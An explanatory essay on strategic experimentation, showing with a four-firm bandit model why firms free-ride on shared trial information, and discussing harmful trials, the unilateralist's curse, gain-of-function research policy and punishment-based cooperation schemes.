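# How to restore efficient experimentation when everyone would rather learn from others' trials

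## Why too few trials are run when everyone can learn from them

Economists use the term strategic experimentation when several parties can each try something uncertain and see how the others' attempts turn out. A health authority that gives its patients a new drug learns whether the drug works, and so do the authorities next door. An oil company that drills in an unexplored basin pays for the well, while every company with a licence nearby learns from the result. Because whoever goes first pays for the trial and everyone shares the knowledge, each has a reason to wait. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the older theory of a single experimenter to many and concluded that the information from a trial is a public good, so people free-ride on it as they do on other public goods.

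Remedies include subsidies, prizes, publication duties and research consortia. To judge any of them, we need to know how large the shortfall in trials is and what causes it. A small model shows both clearly.

### A safe option and a risky one

The model comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004). A "bandit" here is a slot machine, as in "one-armed bandit". Each firm divides its time between a safe option, which pays a known income, and a risky one. The risky option is either good for every firm or bad for every firm, and nobody knows which. It pays lump sums at random times if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A trial is a period that a firm spends on the risky option before its quality is known. Every firm sees all the trials and their results.

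What the firms know at any moment fits into one number, the belief: the probability they currently assign to the risky option being good. One success sends the belief to 1, since a bad option never pays. News of this kind, which settles the question, is conclusive. Without a success the belief sinks. If *K* firms are running trials and a good option pays at rate λ, the belief *p* changes over a short time d*t* by

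d*p* = −*K*λ*p*(1 − *p*) d*t*.

The same movement is simpler to express in odds. The logarithm of the odds against the risky option rises by λ for each unit of trial time, whichever firm supplies it, so four firms trying for a week teach as much as one firm trying for four weeks.

The following numbers define the four-firm example, which later sections reuse. The safe option pays 1 per unit of time. A good risky option pays lump sums of 2, which arrive on average once per unit of time, and a bad one pays nothing. The discount rate is 1, so a permanent income of 1 per unit of time is worth 1 today. The firms initially believe that the risky option is good with probability 1/2.

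Suppose a lone firm is deciding whether to run one last short trial before giving up for good. During the trial it forgoes the safe income of 1 and expects 2*p* from the risky option, so the trial costs it 1 − 2*p* per unit of time. Success arrives at rate *p*, and the firm would then move to the risky option permanently, raising the value of its income from 1 to 2, a gain of 1. The trial is worth running as long as *p* exceeds 1 − 2*p*, or equivalently 1/3. This is the lone firm's stopping belief, at or below which it runs no further trials.

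A firm that cared only about today's income would quit at 1/2, where the two options pay the same on average. The lone firm continues below that point because it is willing to give up some income today for information.

### What a planner counts and a firm leaves out

Suppose instead that a planner directs all four firms and wants their total payoff to be as high as possible. The cost of a trial has not changed. The gain has, because a success anywhere lets four firms switch and each of them gains 1. The planner therefore compares 4*p* with 1 − 2*p* and stops at 1/6. For *N* firms in general, with safe income *s*, average income *g* from a good option, and μ for the discount rate divided by λ, Keller and colleagues give the planner's stopping belief as

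*p*\* = μ*s* / [(μ + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*],

which in the example comes to 1/(*N* + 2).

When the belief is between 1/6 and 1/3, trials are worthwhile for the group, but no single firm will pay for them. At a belief of 1/4, a last unit of trial time costs the firm that runs it 0.5 and brings an expected 0.25 to each of the four firms. The group's total gain of 1 exceeds the cost, but the firm's own gain doesn't, so none of the four runs the trial. This happens even though no firm is confused or badly informed. Each weighs the whole cost against only its own share of the gain, whereas the planner weighs it against everyone's.

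The efficient benchmark is the amount of trial time the planner would order. The starting belief is 1/2 that the risky option is good, which means odds of 1 to 1 against it. Firms that stop when the belief falls to 1/3 stop at odds of 2 to 1 against, after ln 2 = 0.69 units of trial time. The planner continues until the odds reach 5 to 1, which takes ln 5 = 1.61 units. If the risky option is good, the firms have a 50% chance of finding out before they stop, and the planner has an 80% chance.

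### Too few trials, and too slowly

Keller and colleagues' analysis of Markov equilibria shows how the four independent firms could behave. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its behaviour on its own. In a Markov equilibrium, behaviour also depends only on the current belief, not on who did what before. Exactly one Markov equilibrium treats all the firms alike. In it, trials stop at a belief of 1/3, just as they would for a lone firm, so adding firms does not increase the total number of trials.

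The chance to learn from one another slows the firms down. At beliefs above 1/3, each firm would run trials if it were alone, but now it can wait to learn from the others' trials. At a belief of 0.4, a lone firm would work on the risky option full-time. Under Keller and colleagues' formula for the symmetric equilibrium, each of the four firms spends less than 5% of its time on that option, so together they do less than a fifth of the work one firm would do alone. The planner would have all four work on it full-time.

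The free-riding firms also experiment more slowly. The planner's firms work in parallel, so they complete their 1.61 units in 0.40 units of calendar time. By then the free-riding firms have run about 0.36 units between them, which gives them a 30% chance of having found a good option, compared with 80% for the planner. By the time a lone firm would have finished its 0.69 units, the four free-riding firms have run about 0.42. They never quite finish. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that effort dwindles near the stopping belief, so the belief approaches it more and more slowly.

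| | One firm alone | Four firms, symmetric Markov equilibrium | Four firms under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping belief | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total trial time if nothing succeeds | 0.69 | 0.69 (in the limit) | 1.61 |
| Chance of finding a good option | 50% | 50% (in the limit) | 80% |
| Calendar time needed | 0.69 | unending | 0.40 |
| Average payoff per firm | 1.125 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

The safe option alone yields 1, so experimenting adds 0.27 per firm under the planner and 0.15 when firms free-ride. Free-riding therefore loses more than two fifths of the possible gain. The firms still do slightly better than they would in isolation because they share the cost of experimenting.

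The two shortfalls need separate treatment because a remedy can fix only one of them. The simplest example is a rota. Keller and colleagues also study equilibria in which firms take turns, with one or more working full-time while the rest wait. In the four-firm example, this gets the 0.69 units done in at most 0.69 units of time. The more evenly the firms share the burden, the faster they go and the more they earn in total. But as long as each firm changes roles only a finite number of times, some firm must run the last trial, and it has no reason to continue past 1/3. An industry body that only draws up a schedule can therefore expect to speed up trials without increasing their total number.

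The exception is when firms swap roles infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, so that no firm ever has a last turn. Total trial time can then come close to the efficient amount, although the trials still happen too slowly. This seems a poor basis for policy. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) treats these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when firms make decisions at regular intervals.

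Firms also run too few trials outside the Markov setting, provided that news is conclusive and public. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, let two firms move alternately and respond to the past in any way. Every equilibrium has exactly as many failed trials as one firm would run alone, and only the timing varies. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, add a mediator who passes messages between the firms. Trials still stop at the same belief as for a lone firm, because each firm already knows everything the other knows.

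The best measurement of how much this matters in practice comes from the North Sea. In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) used drilling records from 1964 to 1990 to estimate how companies chose between drilling now and waiting for a neighbour's well. He estimates that a company had a 64% chance of learning the result of a rival's well. In his simulations, removing the incentive to free-ride brings exploration forward by about a year and a half, increases the total amount of exploration, and raises the industry's surplus by 52%. These figures come from an estimated model in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and no regulator has yet observed the 52% gain.

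In the opposite exercise, Hodgson held the incentive to free-ride fixed and let every company see every result. Surplus rose by 24% because companies stopped drilling where others had already found nothing. Secrecy would reduce free-riding, but it would also eliminate this benefit.

### When one success does not settle the matter

Many real results shift beliefs without settling them. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) changes the model so that a bad option also succeeds occasionally, but less often than a good one. After a success, the belief that the option is good jumps but stays short of certainty.

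The encouragement effect, as Bolton and Harris called it, works against free-riding. A firm may keep running trials past the point where it would have quit alone, because a success would draw the others back in, and their trials would teach it more. But when news is conclusive, a success leaves nothing more to learn, so the others' return is worth nothing to the firm.

Keller and Rady prove that the encouragement effect appears in every Markov equilibrium of their model, and that all of these equilibria are still inefficient. Hörner and colleagues give a numerical example with five firms and inconclusive news. A lone firm stops experimenting when its belief falls to 0.45, and a planner stops at 0.27. In the symmetric equilibrium the five firms stop at 0.40, so encouragement closes a little over a quarter of the gap.

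### What a designer has to find out first

The four-firm example fixes by assumption several things that a funder or regulator has to establish before choosing a remedy.

When effort is hidden, a funder sees successes but cannot tell a failed trial from one that was never run, so a payment for trials becomes a payment for claiming to have run them. The effect among the firms themselves is less obvious. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model in which partners share the reward from a single breakthrough and work harder when they cannot watch one another. If a partner visibly slacks, there are fewer failures than expected, so the others stay more hopeful and work more later, and the partner gains by slacking. The effect reverses when the partners fear a breakdown instead of hoping for a breakthrough, because visible slacking then discourages the others.

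A prize or bounty requires results that an outsider can verify. Whether other firms can see the results also matters, because it changes how many trials firms run. When firms see each other's choices but not the results, Renault and colleagues find at least as many trials as when results are public, since a firm that keeps trying may have had a success that the others can't see. In equilibria without randomization, the number of trials can reach twice the efficient number. A regulator who assumes there are too few trials when results are private could be subsidizing an excess.

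How much firms can achieve by themselves depends on whether news is conclusive. Hörner and colleagues show that history-dependent equilibria, in which firms can punish past conduct, restore the efficient benchmark for some kinds of inconclusive news. When a single success is conclusive, however, firms in these equilibria still stop at the same belief as a lone firm. It also matters whether the news is good or bad. If news arrives as breakdowns, firms grow more optimistic when none occur, and a planner would continue trials until one does.

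In the example, one firm's success takes no customers from another. If rivals instead lose from each other's discoveries, they have reason to race and to conceal what they find, and the shortage of trials may shrink or disappear. A trial may also harm people who had no say in it, in which case the planner's 1/6 is the wrong target.

Finally, someone has to pay for the extra trials. If none succeeds, moving the four firms from a stopping belief of 1/3 to 1/6 takes another 0.92 units of trial time, during which they give up 0.92 of safe income. On average the firms would gain more than they spend, so in principle they could fund the trials themselves if they could hold one another to it. If taxpayers fund them instead, each unit of tax raised costs the economy something beyond that unit, called the shadow cost of public funds. Counting that cost, trials are no longer worth funding once the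 belief gets close to 1/6.

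## Checking whether more trials are wanted when a trial can harm everyone

Most remedies for free-riding add trials, so they help only if an extra trial does the other parties more good than harm. Theorists often assume that it does. Hörner and colleagues limit their results to cases where one firm's research benefits the others overall, counting both competition and what the firms learn. A funder should check whether this condition holds before choosing a remedy. If an extra trial harms the others on balance, free-riding limits the damage, and curing it makes everyone worse off.

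### The sign of a trial's outside effect

Suppose now that when a firm in the four-firm example tests a bad option, each of the other three suffers an expected loss at rate *x* per unit of trial time, while testing a good option harms nobody. For simplicity, assume that the firms discover the damage too late to learn anything from it.

Now consider a firm that watches someone else run one last short trial at belief *p*. As in the original example, the chance of a success is worth *p* to it. With probability 1 − *p* the option is bad and the watching firm loses *x*. Per unit of trial time, the trial is therefore worth

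*p* − (1 − *p*)*x*

to each of the other firms. This is negative once *x* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that the option is good. Those odds are 1/2 at a belief of 1/3, where firms left to themselves stop. They are 1/5 at a belief of 1/6, where the planner stops if trials are harmless.

A funder who checks only at today's belief whether more trials would help or hurt the other firms can be wrong, because the answer can change as the belief falls. If *x* is 0.3, the first trials after the belief drops below 1/3 help the other firms, but the last ones before it reaches 1/6 hurt them.

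The planner also counts the cost to the firm running the trial. As before, she starts from a belief of 1/2, and she stops when the odds against the option reach 5/(1 + 3*x*).

| Loss *x* to each other firm | Planner's stopping belief | Trial time the planner orders | Trial time the firms run by themselves (in the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
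| 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 4/3 or more | none | 0 | 0.69 |

The last column never changes because no firm counts what the others gain or lose. At *x* = 0.5 the ignored gains and losses cancel out, and above that the firms run too many trials. If the firm running the trial also loses *x*, it stops sooner, and the firms run too many trials only when *x* exceeds 1. The most worrying experimenters are therefore those the damage can't reach.

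### When the loss cannot be undone

Suppose that testing a bad option sets off a disaster at rate *h* per unit of trial time, and that the disaster permanently ends every firm's income. At the stopping point each firm has a safe income worth 1 today. Each firm would lose all of it in a disaster, so *x* equals *h*. At a belief of 1/3 the other firms would still accept any *h* below 1/2, because a success would double their income, a gain as large as the loss from a disaster.

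That balance disappears when the disaster also harms people who gain nothing from a success. With 97 bystanders added, each with an income worth 1, the outside effect is 3*p* − 100(1 − *p*)*h*. At a belief of 1/3, it turns negative once *h* exceeds 0.015. The tolerable hazard has fallen by a factor of more than 30, although the firms and the risky option are unchanged.

The loss also includes all later payoffs, even those from discoveries not yet made, while a success brings only the improvement from this one option. The more the future is worth, the smaller the hazard anyone should accept to learn about a single option a little sooner.

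If a loss is recoverable, the firms can stop when they see damage and keep what remains, but a disaster of this kind leaves them nothing. The only loss from postponing a trial is the delay. This difference is a good reason to measure *h* by safer means first if nobody knows it well.

### The most optimistic party decides

So far everyone has agreed on how harmful a trial is. In practice each party makes its own estimate, and public trial results won't bring the estimates together if the harm is rare. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed what happens when any one of several parties can go ahead alone. They assume that all of them want only the common good. Each estimates the value of the initiative with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *q* of wrongly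 judging a harmful initiative to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* parties goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If an initiative has a true value of −1 and each decider's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, a single decider will wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts rises to 50% with four deciders, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. This happens even though no one is selfish or biased, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

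This is the unilateralist's curse, and free-riding offers little protection against it. Nine laboratories may hold back while the tenth goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The obvious first step is to pool evidence, but that may be impractical, and the parties often still disagree afterward. Each party can also require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below her own valuation. If the parties expect initiatives to be worth zero on average, with values that vary as much as their estimation errors, the best threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, the chance that any of the four launches the harmful initiative above drops from 50% to 9%, and an initiative worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

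Parties that can't make such calculations can hand the decision to an existing institution or take a vote. A majority vote among five cuts the 58% chance of a mistake to 3%. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias. In the best-known real case, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975.

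If an industry body polls only the firms equipped to run a trial, it leaves out the firms that thought the trial too dangerous to prepare for, so the result is biased towards going ahead.

An obvious objection to the principle proposed by Bostrom and colleagues is that much progress began with people who defied their peers. The principle would seem to have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it might not have done well in the past, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that a strong habit of deference may have offset the curse in the past. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may still conform enough by instinct, in which case a deliberate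 rule would make them defer too much. A post titled *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* raises the separate doubt that the curse affects only those who fail to allow for it.

These are fair objections to a rule for everyone's conduct, but they apply less to a regulator facing one identified hazard. Even if defiance has been beneficial on average, that average is a poor guide to trials whose worst outcome nobody can reverse. To allow for the curse, a laboratory also needs to know roughly how many others could act, and it may not.

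### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents so that they spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. The public dispute over it began in late 2011, after the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. A laboratory that does this work bears a small part of the risk, since the whole world is exposed to any virus that escapes, and the knowledge is shared just as widely.

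Defenders say the knowledge helps with vaccines and preparedness. Anthony Fauci, who then headed the US institute for infectious diseases, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that research had to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson quotes that argument in *The Fauci factor* (2026) to attack it. In *Virology under the Microscope*, a group of virologists add that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a pandemic more likely, and that strict oversight already covered the few that could. They accept that some experiments are too risky to run.

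The opponents doubt both the benefit and the safety. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that creating new pandemic pathogens fails a test from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics. Under that test, an experiment that endangers life must bring benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could deliver. Wain-Hobson complains that nobody weighed risks against benefits beforehand and points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, not from H5N1.

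The two sides disagree about both *p* and *x* in the test above, and their estimates of *x* are very far apart. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, sets out both sides' figures. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per year for each laboratory doing such work. Fouchier put it at once in 33 billion years.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed the risk for the US government and, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind causes a global pandemic. It estimated 4 million to 80 million deaths for laboratory outbreaks of ordinary influenza viruses. Multiplying the two low estimates gives 80 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the two high ones gives 80,000, so even this careful assessment leaves *x* uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

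Small yearly risks also add up across laboratories and years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for the yearly risk applied to each laboratory, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%.

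Under a policy dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) no longer funds "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The definition covers seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. A single independent body must review research that only might produce such an outcome, and should finish within 90 days where practicable. Researchers who find that their work may have met this definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

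The ban covers only federally funded work, and extending it to other work would take legislation. Agencies have until mid-November to issue guidance. An executive order of May 2025 suspended funding, and the suspension continues until the guidance and the new reviews are in place.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy's broad categories will hamper responses to outbreaks. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

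### How the usual remedies backfire

In the example of four firms with *x* at 0.5, suppose a funder overlooks the harm and subsidizes trials until the firms stop at 1/6 instead of 1/3. The subsidy adds 0.92 units of trial time, all of which harms the other firms. By the end, each unit of one firm's trial time loses 0.25 for each of the other three firms and another 0.5 for that firm and the funder combined. With pathogens, a subsidy can also draw new laboratories into the field, and each adds its own yearly risk.

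A prize rewards success without deducting anything for harm done along the way, and it also attracts entrants. If it raises the number of independent decision-makers from four to ten, the chance that someone launches the harmful initiative in the earlier calculation rises from 50% to 82%. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science already has this problem, because honours go to those who come first.

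Reassuring disclosures can be accurate and still be weak evidence about rare disasters. US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, and none of those led to a death or to further spread. But even a decade without a pandemic from the 14 bird flu laboratories would reveal little about the risk. It would happen 87% of the time at Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher risk estimate and 99% of the time at their lower one, so it would barely help anyone tell which estimate was right.

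A report may still reassure people more than it should. If it raises all five deciders' estimates by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of them launches the harmful initiative rises from 58% to 84%. Disclosing how to make a dangerous strain also increases the number of people who could act.

### Liability, permits, staged trials and containment

Liability for damage can overcorrect when used alone, because a firm that compensates the other three in full bears all of the harm but keeps only its own quarter of the gain. At *x* = 0.2, the firm stops at a belief of 0.44, whereas it would continue to 0.33 without liability and the planner would continue to 0.24. Once *x* reaches 1/3, the firm won't run even the first trial, although the planner would order 0.92 units.

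*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes avoiding this by putting a price on the risk and adding it to the cost of the research project. The price would be set either by a central assessment or by insurers under compulsory liability cover. A public funder can then weigh the full cost against the benefit to everyone. The proposal is weakest when the worst case is very large, because a laboratory that could pay for only a thousandth of a pandemic will behave as if *x* were a thousandth of its true size. Insurance closes only part of this gap if the insurer caps its cover.

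Permits don't depend on anyone's ability to pay, so they suit irreversible losses better. If every laboratory needs a permit, they also take the decision away from the most optimistic laboratory. The American policy doesn't cover every laboratory, and Bostrom and colleagues note that national rules don't remove the unilateralist's curse between countries.

Too many reviewers create the opposite error, blocking worthwhile trials. Suppose a trial is worth +1, and each of four independent reviewers can block it and misjudges it 16% of the time. About half of such trials will then be blocked. Under the new policy, a doubtful project passes through the investigator, an institutional committee, the funding agency and the national review body. If they all look at the same evidence, their errors will overlap and fewer good trials will be lost. A regulator should still give the final decision to one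 body, with a deadline.

Permit systems can also fail to work as planned. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines in the May 2025 order had passed without a new policy, and that there were signs that the federal government was still funding risky virology.

A regulator can approve a trial in stages instead of allowing or banning it outright, permitting a small or weakened version first and setting in advance which results would justify the next step. The early stages should measure the hazard as well as the benefit. Routine screening of laboratory staff for infection, the safeguard studied in the screening paper, could serve as a stopping signal. The American policy requires researchers to halt when the risk grows, but it does not let good early results unlock banned work. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International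 Projects* (2026), a plan to reduce the risk must ensure that banned research does not occur and cannot authorize such research. Staging does not help where the first small trial could already cause the disaster.

The remaining option is to subsidize only contained trials. Suppose that containment cuts *x* from 0.5 to 0.05 and adds 0.2 to the cost of each unit of trial time. The planner then continues until the belief falls to 0.22 instead of 0.33, which takes 1.27 units of trial time instead of 0.69. In this example, containment justifies nearly twice as much experimentation even though it makes trials more expensive, so a subsidy makes sense again if it pays only for contained trials.

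Allen Segal of the ASM likewise told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. *A Plea for Caution*, written during the first H5N1 dispute, would confine the work to a few laboratories at the highest security level. Computer modelling removes the risk of escape because it uses no actual virus, and the American policy leaves it largely unrestricted.

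A funder offering such a subsidy has to be able to inspect the setting, or it will end up paying for trials that are only claimed to be contained. It also has to keep requiring permits for trials outside containment, because a promising contained result makes the dangerous version more tempting to everyone who reads about it.

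## Using the threat of stopping to keep everyone experimenting

Where more trials are wanted, the cheapest remedy would be an agreement that the firms enforce themselves. Markov equilibrium rules this out by definition, because firms treat one that shirked last month exactly like one that did its share. Real firms remember who shirked, so Hörner and colleagues studied history-dependent equilibria. They found that much of the severe free-riding in the earlier models came from the Markov assumption. How much free-riding the firms can overcome depends on how the results of trials arrive.

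### Normal play and punishment

In their model, firms can change what they do only at short, regular intervals, and everyone sees what each firm did and how it turned out. The firms follow a scheme with two states.

In normal play, all the firms run trials full-time as long as the belief is above some low threshold. If one firm switches to the safe option when it should be running trials, punishment starts in the next interval. All the firms then stay on the safe option unless they are almost certain that the risky option is good, so the firm that shirked no longer learns from the others.

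After each interval of punishment, a public random draw determines whether the firms return to normal play. If a firm runs a trial during the interval, there is no draw and punishment continues. The firms need this incentive because punishment is unattractive for the punishers too. At a belief of 0.6 in the four-firm example, each firm would rather run trials, even alone. The chance of returning to normal play has to be just large enough to make waiting during punishment as good as running trials alone. At beliefs so low that a lone firm would quit anyway, the firms don't need the incentive.

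The scheme treats the culprit and the other firms identically. Economists call this a strongly symmetric equilibrium, meaning that all firms behave in the same way after any history. Hörner and colleagues prove that, when the intervals are very short, schemes that give firms different roles can't produce a higher average payoff than the best symmetric scheme, or a lower one than the worst.

The worst punishment the other firms can impose leaves a firm with what it could earn alone, because they can stop their own trials but can't prevent it from running trials and using the results. In the four-firm example, with a starting belief of 1/2, a firm could earn an average payoff of 1.125 alone.

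### What the theorem says about different kinds of news

Results can arrive in two ways in this model. Successes come as separate events, at rate λ₁ if the risky option is good and at a lower rate λ₀ if it is bad. There can also be a continuous stream of income, which fluctuates around an average that may depend on the option's quality. The informativeness of that stream, ρ, is the squared difference between the good and bad averages divided by the variance of the noise, so it is zero if the averages are the same.

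Let *p*\* be the planner's stopping belief and *p*₁ the lone firm's. Theorem 1 describes what happens as the interval between decisions shrinks towards zero. The best average payoff in any equilibrium approaches what the firms would earn if all of them ran trials full-time above a certain belief *p̂* and none did below it. The worst approaches the lone firm's payoff. The value of *p̂* lies between *p*\* and *p*₁, and the theorem fixes it as follows:

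- If ρ > 0, then *p̂* = *p*\*, so the firms can reach the efficient benchmark.
- If ρ = 0, then *p̂* = *p*\* only when a success at *p*\* leaves the belief at or below *p*₁.
- If ρ = 0 and λ₀ = 0, so that a success is conclusive, then *p̂* = *p*₁.

When ρ = 0, the exact value solves

*N*λ(*p̂*)[*V*(*j*(*p̂*)) − *s*] − (*N* − 1)λ(*p̂*)[*V*₁(*j*(*p̂*)) − *s*] = *r*[*s* − *m*(*p̂*)].

Here λ(*p*) is the expected rate of successes at belief *p*, and *j*(*p*) = λ₁*p*/λ(*p*) is the belief just after a success. *V* is a firm's payoff when all *N* cooperate down to *p̂*, and *V*₁ is its payoff alone. The safe income is *s*, the risky option's expected income is *m*(*p*), and *r* is the discount rate. The right-hand side is what a firm saves by skipping the last trial, and the left-hand side is what it gives up. Skipping leaves only *N* − 1 firms working, which makes a success less likely, and the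 firm is on its own afterwards, whereas cooperation would have continued after a success if it had taken part.

The equation is about the last trial because the threat is weakest there. When the belief is just above the threshold, a short period without success pushes it below, and everyone stops whether or not somebody shirked, so the others can punish a shirker only if a success arrives.

Suppose good news arrives but is so weak that the belief is still no higher than *p*₁. The other firms can then refuse to continue, and a firm that skipped its trial won't continue alone, so its skipping ends the experimentation for everyone. Each firm therefore compares the cost of one trial with the information from all *N*, as the planner does.

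A stronger success raises the belief above *p*₁. The shirker would then experiment even alone, so it loses less from being cut off, and the firms stop at a belief between *p*\* and *p*₁. After a conclusive success, the others have no useful information left to withhold.

With a continuous stream, the belief moves up or down in tiny steps, so good news is always likely but never raises it much. The gain from shirking for an interval of length Δ is proportional to Δ, while the loss is at least proportional to Δ^(3/4), which is much larger when Δ is small. For example, if Δ is 0.0001, Δ^(3/4) is 0.001, ten times as large.

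The theorem gives full efficiency for every positive ρ, however small, but only in the limit of ever shorter intervals. It therefore doesn't show that a small amount of noisy data always solves the problem. Hörner and colleagues warn that at any fixed interval, a tiny uptick and a jump differ only in degree.

For separate successes, a rule of thumb is that firms cannot reach full efficiency if λ₀ is no more than λ₁/*N*. With five firms, for example, full efficiency requires a bad option to succeed more than a fifth as often as a good one. Above that threshold, efficiency is easier to reach when firms are more numerous or more patient.

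### Five firms and inconclusive successes

Hörner and colleagues work through a case with five firms and no informative stream. The safe option pays 1, and each success pays 1.5. A good option produces an average of one success per unit of time, and a bad one produces 0.2. The discount rate is 1.

| | Stopping belief |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0.270 |
| Best history-dependent equilibrium | 0.399 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 0.450 |
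| One firm alone | 0.455 |

A success when the belief is 0.270 would raise it to 0.65, where a firm that had shirked would keep experimenting alone, so the threat of stopping can't make the firms follow the planner's rule. The threat closes about 30% of the gap between the belief at which a lone firm stops and the belief at which the planner would stop.

Hörner and colleagues measure the externality as the difference between a firm's payoff under the planner and its payoff alone. At a belief of 0.450, the best equilibrium internalizes 52.5% of this externality. The symmetric Markov equilibrium internalizes none, because its firms have just quit experimenting at that belief. The percentage depends on the belief chosen, and their payoff formulas give about 70% for the best equilibrium at a belief of 1/2.

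The encouragement effect is very small here, moving the stopping belief only from 0.455 to 0.450. It also seems to be weak in the paper's other five-firm example, described earlier, which adds a weak continuous stream. That example seemed to show a larger effect, but the paper's formula, applied to the parameters it lists, puts the lone firm's stopping belief there at about 0.41, not 0.45.

### Faster trials but no more of them

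In the four-firm example, where a success is conclusive, the equation above gives the lone firm's stopping belief of 1/3.

At beliefs above 1/3, however, the threat works well. At a belief of 0.4, each firm can expect an average income of 1.08 if they cooperate and 1.025 on its own, while shirking for 0.01 units of time saves it only 0.002. The firms can therefore keep one another experimenting full-time at a belief where free-riders would run hardly any trials.

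| | Symmetric Markov equilibrium | Best history-dependent equilibrium | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping belief | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total trial time if nothing succeeds | 0.69 (in the limit) | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Chance of finding a good option | 50% (in the limit) | 50% | 80% |
| Calendar time needed | unending | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Average payoff per firm | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.27 |

The threat of stopping recovers about half of these firms' loss from free-riding, entirely by making them experiment faster. They also experiment faster under the threat than under a rota. Getting them to run the further trials that the planner would order requires something else, such as outside money.

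The equilibrium behind these figures is more complicated than the two-state scheme. When successes are conclusive, firms very close to the stopping belief have to randomize between the two options, and past conduct determines which of several continuations they follow. The range of beliefs where this happens vanishes as the intervals shorten, so it barely affects payoffs, but an industry body would struggle to write these rules into an agreement.

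### When firms could rely on the threat

Firms can punish shirking only if they see it. They also need to see each other's results, because otherwise they no longer share one belief on which to base the rule. The theorem assumes that every firm's choices and results are public. When monitoring is imperfect, treating all firms alike may no longer be the best they can do. An industry body can help by keeping a register of trials and inspecting them. It also needs a way to recognize honest delays, so that a broken drilling rig doesn't set off a punishment for everyone.

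The firms must also be able to react quickly. If the discount rate is 10% a year, one unit of time in the four-firm example is ten years, and the full-time programme from 1/2 down to 1/3 takes about 21 months. Firms that set research budgets once a year could respond only once before it ended. The threat is more effective where trials are short and start often, as with small changes to a production process, than where a single trial takes years.

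Patience matters because the punishment comes later. Firms that care only about current income ignore it, and so might a firm close to bankruptcy or a manager about to leave. When successes are inconclusive, *p̂* falls as the number of firms, *N*, rises, because a shirker has more to lose if everyone stops. This is surprising, since large groups usually find cooperation harder. It holds only if members of the larger group can still see what each other does.

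Credibility seems the hardest condition to meet. To punish one shirker, all the firms have to give up trials that would benefit them. No firm gains by abandoning the punishment on its own, so the scheme is an equilibrium. But the firms would all earn more if they agreed to forget the offence and start again, and a firm that expects this has little to fear from shirking. For a health authority, the threat would mean denying its own patients a promising drug because a neighbouring authority had shirked. Few authorities would do this, and a regulator would have good reason to stop them.

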